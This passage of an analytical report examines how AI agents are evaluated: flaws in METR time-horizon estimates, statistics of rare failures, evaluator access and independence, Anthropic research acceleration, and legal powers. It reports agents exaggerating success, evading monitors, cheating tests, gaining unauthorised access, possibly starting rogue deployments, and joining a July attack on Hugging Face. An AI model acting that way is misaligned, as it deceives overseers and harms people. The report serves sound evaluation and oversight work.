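| A single mistake seldom matters | One mistake can ruin the project |
| Nothing changes unless the agent acts | Conditions change during the work |

No model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. He also suspects that models had memorised some answers. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could check, 11 had public solutions, and the tasks in another 10 were public.

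Witkin's harshest criticism concerns the people METR timed. METR recruited them mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, so they could earn more by working slowly, despite bonuses for speed. They also knew less about the tasks than specialists would. Witkin argues that this inflates the times for long tasks more than for short ones, because a specialist might finish a long task many times faster but could save hardly any time on a very short one. If he is right, the long tasks are much shorter than METR thinks, and time horizons have been growing more slowly than it estimates.

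METR didn't comment on the article, but it addresses many of the same points in its published notes. It accepts that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work and that the times it lists for humans to complete them are probably too long for someone who knows the project. In its January note on the method's limitations, METR explains that realism is hard to achieve because developers can train their models on any task that a program can score. To avoid overestimating real performance, METR would therefore have to build more realistic tasks than the ones AI companies use for training.

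In response to the argument about growth, the same note argues that METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length should have little effect on the long-run doubling time. That factor is about 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks were half as long as METR estimates and the shortest were correct, the true growth would be 12.3 doublings, and the doubling time would rise from 7 months to about 7.6.

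Witkin could argue that the error is larger. The maintainers of METR's code repository were 5 to 18 times as fast as METR's contractors. If that whole difference applied to the longest tasks and none of it to the shortest, the doubling time would rise from 7 months to between about 8.5 and 10. That is a substantial correction, but horizons would still be growing exponentially. This defense of the trend is weaker over a year or two, because that period covers far fewer doublings.

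Witkin's objections are a strong reason not to infer from a time horizon which jobs AI can do, but they don't justify ignoring the trend. The results on messy tasks come from models released by March 2025, and METR has since found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differ greatly between fields.

Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), at MIT FutureTech, tested a much broader range of work, using more than 3,000 text-based tasks derived from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of jobs. People who do those jobs made over 17,000 evaluations of the results. Performance was high across a wide range of tasks, and it was improving rapidly but without sudden surges. Li and colleagues read METR's results, by contrast, as showing such surges on small sets of tasks. Their own tasks still exclude work that isn't text-based.

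How much realism matters also depends on the threat model. A criminal exploiting a software flaw has a clear goal and can quickly tell whether an attack works, so the task is fairly similar to a clean test. Forecasters may be right to discount a software score heavily when predicting the automation of office work, but applying the same discount to a hacking score could lead an evaluator to badly underestimate the danger.

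### What short, isolated tests leave out

Small budgets are the best-documented reason why tests understate what agents can do. The effect extends beyond the hacking tests described earlier. AISI tested frontier models on seven benchmarks, in fields including mathematics and healthcare, and concluded that testing with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate agents, especially those based on newer models. Success rates rose by up to 25% with more computing power, according to The Decoder, and tasks that take people longer also needed more tokens. A fixed limit therefore lowers scores most on long tasks. A larger budget doesn't always help, though, since the agents that wrote the rejected papers left much of theirs unused.

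An agent in use may also have permissions that nobody tested. If an invoice agent can open only one folder during a test, it has no customer records to leak, so a clean result would be little evidence that it is safe once the company connects it to email. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) gave three agents 12 realistic jobs, in areas such as customer support and office work, and checked whether they leaked data when no attacker was involved. The agents had to recognise which data was sensitive, who was allowed to see it and what they themselves were allowed to access. None of the three was fully correct and fully safe across all the jobs.

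Most tests also run agents one at a time. The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of messages among about 1,200 agents, so testing each agent alone would have missed it. Risk also grows with the number of agents, even when they never communicate. If each of 1,000 independent agents has a 0.1% chance of doing serious damage during a job, the chance that at least one does is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

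Long use has a similar effect. An agent with a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in each hour of work has a 0.8% chance of failing during an eight-hour test, but about a 49% chance over four weeks of continuous work. The hourly risk might also rise as the agent builds up files, memories and unfinished plans. In their six-day runs, Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents drifted from explicit instructions, including a limit on the length of the paper. Exceeding a page limit is harmless, but an agent could drift in the same way from a rule about which servers it may touch.

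Live internet access is the hardest real-world condition to restore to a test because an agent with open access can act against real people during the test, as AISI's July incident showed. Isolating the agent protects those people, but evaluators then can't observe how it would treat them.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a realistic test can miss a failure that happens rarely. Suppose that AISI's 122 runs in July had contained no unsanctioned actions at all. If an agent misbehaves in a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is

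(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit on p, the rate of bad runs, is the value at which the chance of seeing no bad runs in n runs is 5%. When n is more than about 30, the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 122 runs, it is 3/122, or about 2.5%. Even if none of the runs in that evaluation had been bad, the true rate could still have been about 25,000 in every million.

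| Runs with no bad act | Highest rate still plausible | Bad runs per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 122 | 2.5% | 25,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10 |

These are upper limits, so the true rate could be far lower, or even zero. But to show that it is below 1 in 100,000, an evaluator needs about 300,000 runs without a bad act. Those runs would cost $3 million at $10 each, or $780 million at the $2,600 that Epoch AI spent on one of its largest MirrorCode runs. If one bad act occurred, the evaluator would need about 474,000 runs to support the same claim.

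Agents can be dangerous even when they rarely misbehave. Anthropic found unauthorised access to real systems in six of 141,006 runs, as described earlier. An evaluator who made 1,000 similar runs would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing even one such case.

The runs are also good evidence only if reviewers would have noticed any bad act and the agent wasn't behaving well because it recognised a test. If reviewers catch 80% of bad acts, the number of apparently clean runs needed rises from 300,000 to 375,000. If the agent misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it, no number of runs will be enough.

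Choosing tests that represent real use is harder still. An evaluator could reach 300,000 runs by repeating each of 100 tasks 3,000 times, but the result would be precise only for those 100 tasks. Suppose 1% of the situations in real use reliably cause a serious failure. A random selection of 100 situations has about a 37% chance of including none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰), and in that case repeating the runs would never reveal the problem.

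Even data from real use can be unrepresentative. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 transcripts of coding agents, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. The researchers looked for severe cases in which an agent exaggerated its success, for example by declaring an incomplete task done, or weakened monitoring or review without permission, which they call monitor evasion.

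| Source | Exaggerated success | Monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions | 1.9% of 4,990 sessions |
| Transluce's own use | 0.1% of 3,627 sessions | 0.0% of 3,671 sessions |

If Transluce had looked only at its own agents, it would have concluded that such behaviour hardly ever happens. The sample was large enough to estimate the rate precisely, but only for the wrong users.

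Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to reduce the number of tests. They estimate the probability that each query will produce a harmful response, rather than recording only whether it did. Most queries might have a negligible probability, while a few have a much higher one. The highest probability rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so the researchers can extrapolate beyond their sample. Their forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method is promising for models that answer huge numbers of similar requests, but it can't forecast failures caused by a kind of request, or a set of permissions, that is missing from the sample.

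A failure rate doesn't show how bad the failures are, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* proposes measuring their severity separately. It also recommends checking whether an agent behaves consistently from run to run, copes with small changes to its surroundings and can tell when it is likely to fail.

### What evidence from real use can add

Once people start using an agent, evaluators can learn things that no affordable test would have told them. The main sources have different strengths.

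| Evidence | Gap it helps to fill | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release, to a few users at first | Rare failures and untested permissions, while few people are exposed | Misuse, if the first users are unusually careful or honest |
| Monitoring of ordinary use | Failure rates over weeks of work and across many agents | Behaviour that the monitors don't recognise |
| Incident reports | Kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for | Cases that nobody noticed or reported |

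Staged release uses the rule of three. Suppose a developer first gives an agent to 1,000 users, who make 30 runs each. If monitoring would catch any serious failure and finds none in the 30,000 runs, the failure rate for those users is probably below 1 in 10,000. The developer can then admit more users and lower this upper bound on the failure rate further. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the first stage would cause about three serious failures, whereas starting with ten million runs would cause about 1,000.

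However, a staged release helps predict later use only if the early users resemble the later ones. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that were securing their own software, it could learn how the model helped defenders but much less about what criminals would do with it. Developers also cannot reverse a staged release of an open-weight model.

Monitoring is the best source of data on how often known problems occur, since it covers the permissions, tools and long jobs that people actually give agents. METR warns that selection effects make these data hard to interpret. For example, if companies give agents only easy jobs, a low failure rate won't hold once they trust agents with harder ones. Surveys can provide some context. METR's survey also asked technical workers what permissions they gave their agents, and whether agents had taken harmful actions and tried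 to hide them, but METR lacked the capacity to analyse those answers in its report.

Incident reports are better for finding new kinds of failure than for measuring how often they happen. Ten reports could come from a thousand runs or a billion, and a company with good monitoring will report more incidents than a company that doesn't look for them. A useful report would include the number of similar runs, the agent's permissions and how the problem was found.

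Evaluators need to start collecting this evidence before public release, because AI companies use their strongest agents internally first. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on private information from companies about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly instead of tying it to a particular model's release. Regular repetition suits risks that grow as a company gives its agents more work and wider access, even when the model stays the same.

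Collecting evidence from real use means exposing people to the risk first. That may be acceptable for a bad code change or a small data leak, which people can usually repair, but not for a biological attack or for agents that a company can no longer shut down. Before release, a developer needs good evidence that the agent can't cause harms like these or that the safeguards would stop it. Months of use without a disaster are a poor substitute for that evidence.

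## Judging an outside evaluation: access, independence and the step to a risk verdict

Before a release, the company that built an agent and its safeguards owns most of the evidence about them. An outside evaluator's conclusions therefore depend on what the company lets it see. The company can also limit how much of this others can check by restricting what the evaluator publishes.

### What each level of access allows

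| Access | What the evaluator can find out | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What ordinary users can get the agent to do | What the model could do without its filters |
| Version without filters | Something closer to the most the model can do | Whether a failure was deliberate |
| Raw reasoning | Signs of sandbagging, cheating or test awareness | Intentions the model doesn't write down |
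| Internal incident records | How agents have misbehaved in the company's own work | Incidents the company missed or withheld |
| Staff-like access | How the company trains, uses and monitors its agents | Whatever the company puts out of scope |

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, and their developers weren't involved. METR didn't need permission because anyone can download those models, but an evaluator can't learn from the weights how a developer uses its model internally.

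For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version without the usual filters, and the model's raw reasoning. It also supplied a guide to running the model in Codex, answered a questionnaire and shared information about internal incidents. But METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems for incidents the company had missed.

Sometimes an outsider can't realistically repeat the developer's experiment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, the company's family of open-weight models. OpenAI trained the models further to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to do this, so OpenAI asked METR and others to review its methods and results. It changed the procedure in response and published which recommendations it had adopted. Reviewers can catch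 a bad method this way, but their review is no substitute for an independent measurement.

Deeper access creates problems for the evaluator. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer but limits how many colleagues can check the work. Evaluators who hold company secrets are also a target for thieves. An August 2026 notice in METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

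Staff-like access is new. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October 2026 that a METR team had begun to receive it. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. OpenAI instead gives each evaluator the access a particular assessment needs. METR's first assessment, for example, covers only misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can set its own priorities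 within that run, but finding no misbehaviour there would be little evidence of how OpenAI's other models behave.

### Who can block a finding

OpenAI published extracts from its testing contracts in November 2025. Testers sign a confidentiality agreement and need written approval before they publish. Anything an unreleased model produces is confidential, so testers who finish before the release need permission to publish even their own results. OpenAI says its review checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

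METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under similar terms, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. The two sides informally understood that OpenAI would look for confidential details and not judge the conclusions, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

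A favourable report on these terms can still be good evidence about the model if the evaluator endorses it, but the absence of unfavourable reports is much weaker evidence, because readers can't tell whether the evaluators found no problems or a company stopped them from publishing.

Later agreements have given evaluators more freedom.

| Assessment | What the company controls | What the evaluator can reveal about it |
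|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Approval of the published text | The approval requirement and OpenAI's right to block |
| METR's four-company pilot | Its own non-public information, but not the final text | Redactions that METR considers highly relevant |
| METR on research speed at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
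| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |

The pilot's terms date from before the Sol evaluation, so progress has not been steady. Apollo Research's agreement also contains an unusual rule about conversations with OpenAI's employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which discourages OpenAI from staying silent.

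Financial independence is easier to check than editorial control. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results. Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so losing one company's free model access wouldn't ruin it financially. But donations can't buy access to unreleased models, so the companies still have some power over any evaluator.

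Goodfire's work at OpenAI will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

### METR's pilot with four companies

Agents can pose a risk inside a company before they are released, so METR (2025) planned in its November 2025 progress report to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals. The pilot, its first Frontier Risk Report, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026.

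Each company let METR read the raw reasoning of its internal models. METR combined this reasoning and the companies' private information with results from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It then wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each which non-public facts METR could disclose, and wrote a public report on all four companies.

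METR organised the evidence under means (capability), motive (propensity) and opportunity (gaps in the safeguards). Because the evidence was broad, METR could conclude, without the caveats its earlier evaluations had needed, that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not a highly robust one.

The pilot was voluntary, and any company could withdraw without explanation before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't know whether another company took part and left. METR also wanted to keep good relations with the companies. It rarely contested redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The public report is therefore a poor guide to which company was safest, though it is useful for judging the state of the industry in early 2026.

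The March verdict also dates quickly. METR published the report two months after the assessment ended and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Until it does, the verdict is not a reliable description of today's agents.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

In its most detailed study of one company, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

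The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this scale before and since October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent speed relative to earlier speed |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 times (95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
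| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic's models had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. Access to unreleased models affected this result, raising an earlier estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone looking only at public models could still claim that progress had jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, but that the internal models make this reading untenable.

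METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 / 1.2).

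This matters for Anthropic's threshold of dramatic acceleration. One part of the threshold requires twice the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. By this calculation, METR's central figures fall a little short, though a factor of two is well within the uncertainty. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) instead compared the current rate with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Four days after she published her view, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

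Even a true doubling would not show that progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the possible feedback loop into three steps. Better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The extra labour might not raise total effort if researchers lacked the computing power to run more experiments. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in compute, which counts against the strongest version of this worry, but a shortage could still appear later. Davidson also thinks progress sped up partly because it had become easier to make, for example through reinforcement learning. He considers the evidence for a self-sustaining acceleration real but not overwhelming.

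### Whether to trust the estimate

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and withholding it is responsible if one worries about the pace of AI. But readers have to trust METR on much of the argument. Seeing the evidence might not settle the argument, because METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

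The best reason to trust METR is that it used its access to expose a weakness in Anthropic's own account. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same risk report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall, and published that criticism.

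METR also seems not to have sought this answer, since Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. One team member discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

It's less clear that the finding went against Anthropic's interests. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. News that its models were improving twice as fast might worry regulators but attract investors. Anthropic could also narrow the inquiry while it was under way. The plan included a check of how the company divides computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

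There are also technical doubts. The benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and because their tasks are well specified, the acceleration may be smaller on messy work. The lower figure for all developers could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Lewis's objection to capability scales also applies here. If a point on the index does not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, "twice as fast" has no exact meaning.

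The evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up is fairly good, since even METR's lowest alternative estimate is above 1. The factor of two is much less certain. The 80% share due to AI is an expert guess, and readers without the redacted material have almost no way to test it.

### From findings to a verdict

A speed of 1.9 does not by itself determine the level of risk. METR considered the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models low even if the company had already crossed its acceleration threshold. To judge risk from a measurement, an evaluator needs an argument about how much acceleration would be dangerous and what protections would be enough.

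Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against agreed rules, but AI evaluators have no such rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this makes talk of "auditing" premature. Companies don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could verify, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants the evidence made public so that other researchers can develop standards and disagree with the evaluators. Anthropic's response to this kind of demand is that some evidence would help criminals or competitors, so trusted evaluators should see it and publish reasoned conclusions instead. Cotra's case is stronger for evidence about methods and incidents than for training secrets, because researchers can't improve methods they aren't allowed to see.

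Apollo Research's approach could make verdicts easier to check. The developer states specific safety claims, and the evaluator tries to confirm or refute each one. At OpenAI, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
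- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Some of the claims depend on others. If monitors couldn't detect the reasoning, for example, a search of internal records that found no attempts would be weak evidence. Listing the claims separately lets a reader see which of them failed, which a single verdict of "low risk" would hide.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Most of these arrangements also assume that the developer is acting in good faith. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR cautioned that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

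### What evaluators can legally demand

In Britain and the United States, outside testing of frontier models depends on voluntary agreements. Neither the UK AI Security Institute nor its American counterpart can compel a developer to hand over a model. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge has had some effect, since OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way of fulfilling it, but the companies still negotiate the scope of the testing.

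Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information from a developer. If that isn't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access through an interface or to the source code. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

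The July incidents may be the first serious test of these powers. Euronews reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, this is an important gap, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

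Congress has not agreed on an American equivalent. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, would not co-sponsor the AI bill that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, was preparing. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft also would not require evaluators to be licensed, so a company could choose an inexperienced or lenient one.

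### A checklist, applied to GPT-5.6 Sol

A reader can learn a lot about an outside evaluation by asking a few questions, answered below for METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Question | Answer for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| What exactly did the evaluator conclude? | The model would not enable fully automated AI research or reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement |
| Which systems does the conclusion cover? | One model, not OpenAI's other internal models |
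| What could the evaluator see? | The model with and without filters, its raw reasoning, and incidents that OpenAI chose to share |
| Did the tests support the conclusion? | Only weakly, because cheating made the time horizon unreliable |
| What else did the conclusion rest on? | The long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI |
| Who could block or change the report? | OpenAI, where the conclusions depended on non-public information |
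| Who paid? | Nobody paid METR, but it used free model access |
| What would the conclusion not justify? | Any claim that the model would stay within its limits |

METR's main conclusion was reasonable. It required only that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, and several kinds of evidence supported this. Some of that evidence came from OpenAI, so the conclusion was not fully independent, but METR explained the weaknesses clearly enough for readers to judge how much to discount the conclusion.

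METR's other judgement, that OpenAI's ability to catch misbehaviour was somewhat reassuring, has held up less well. METR published it on 26 June. The next day OpenAI's staff received the ExploitGym alert and let the evaluation continue, and in July some agents running Sol joined the attack on Hugging Face.

A company could therefore have relied on METR's report to judge whether Sol could replace its researchers, but not to decide whether to give Sol a hacking task on a poorly isolated network. For that, it needed evidence about containment, which METR had not set out to collect.
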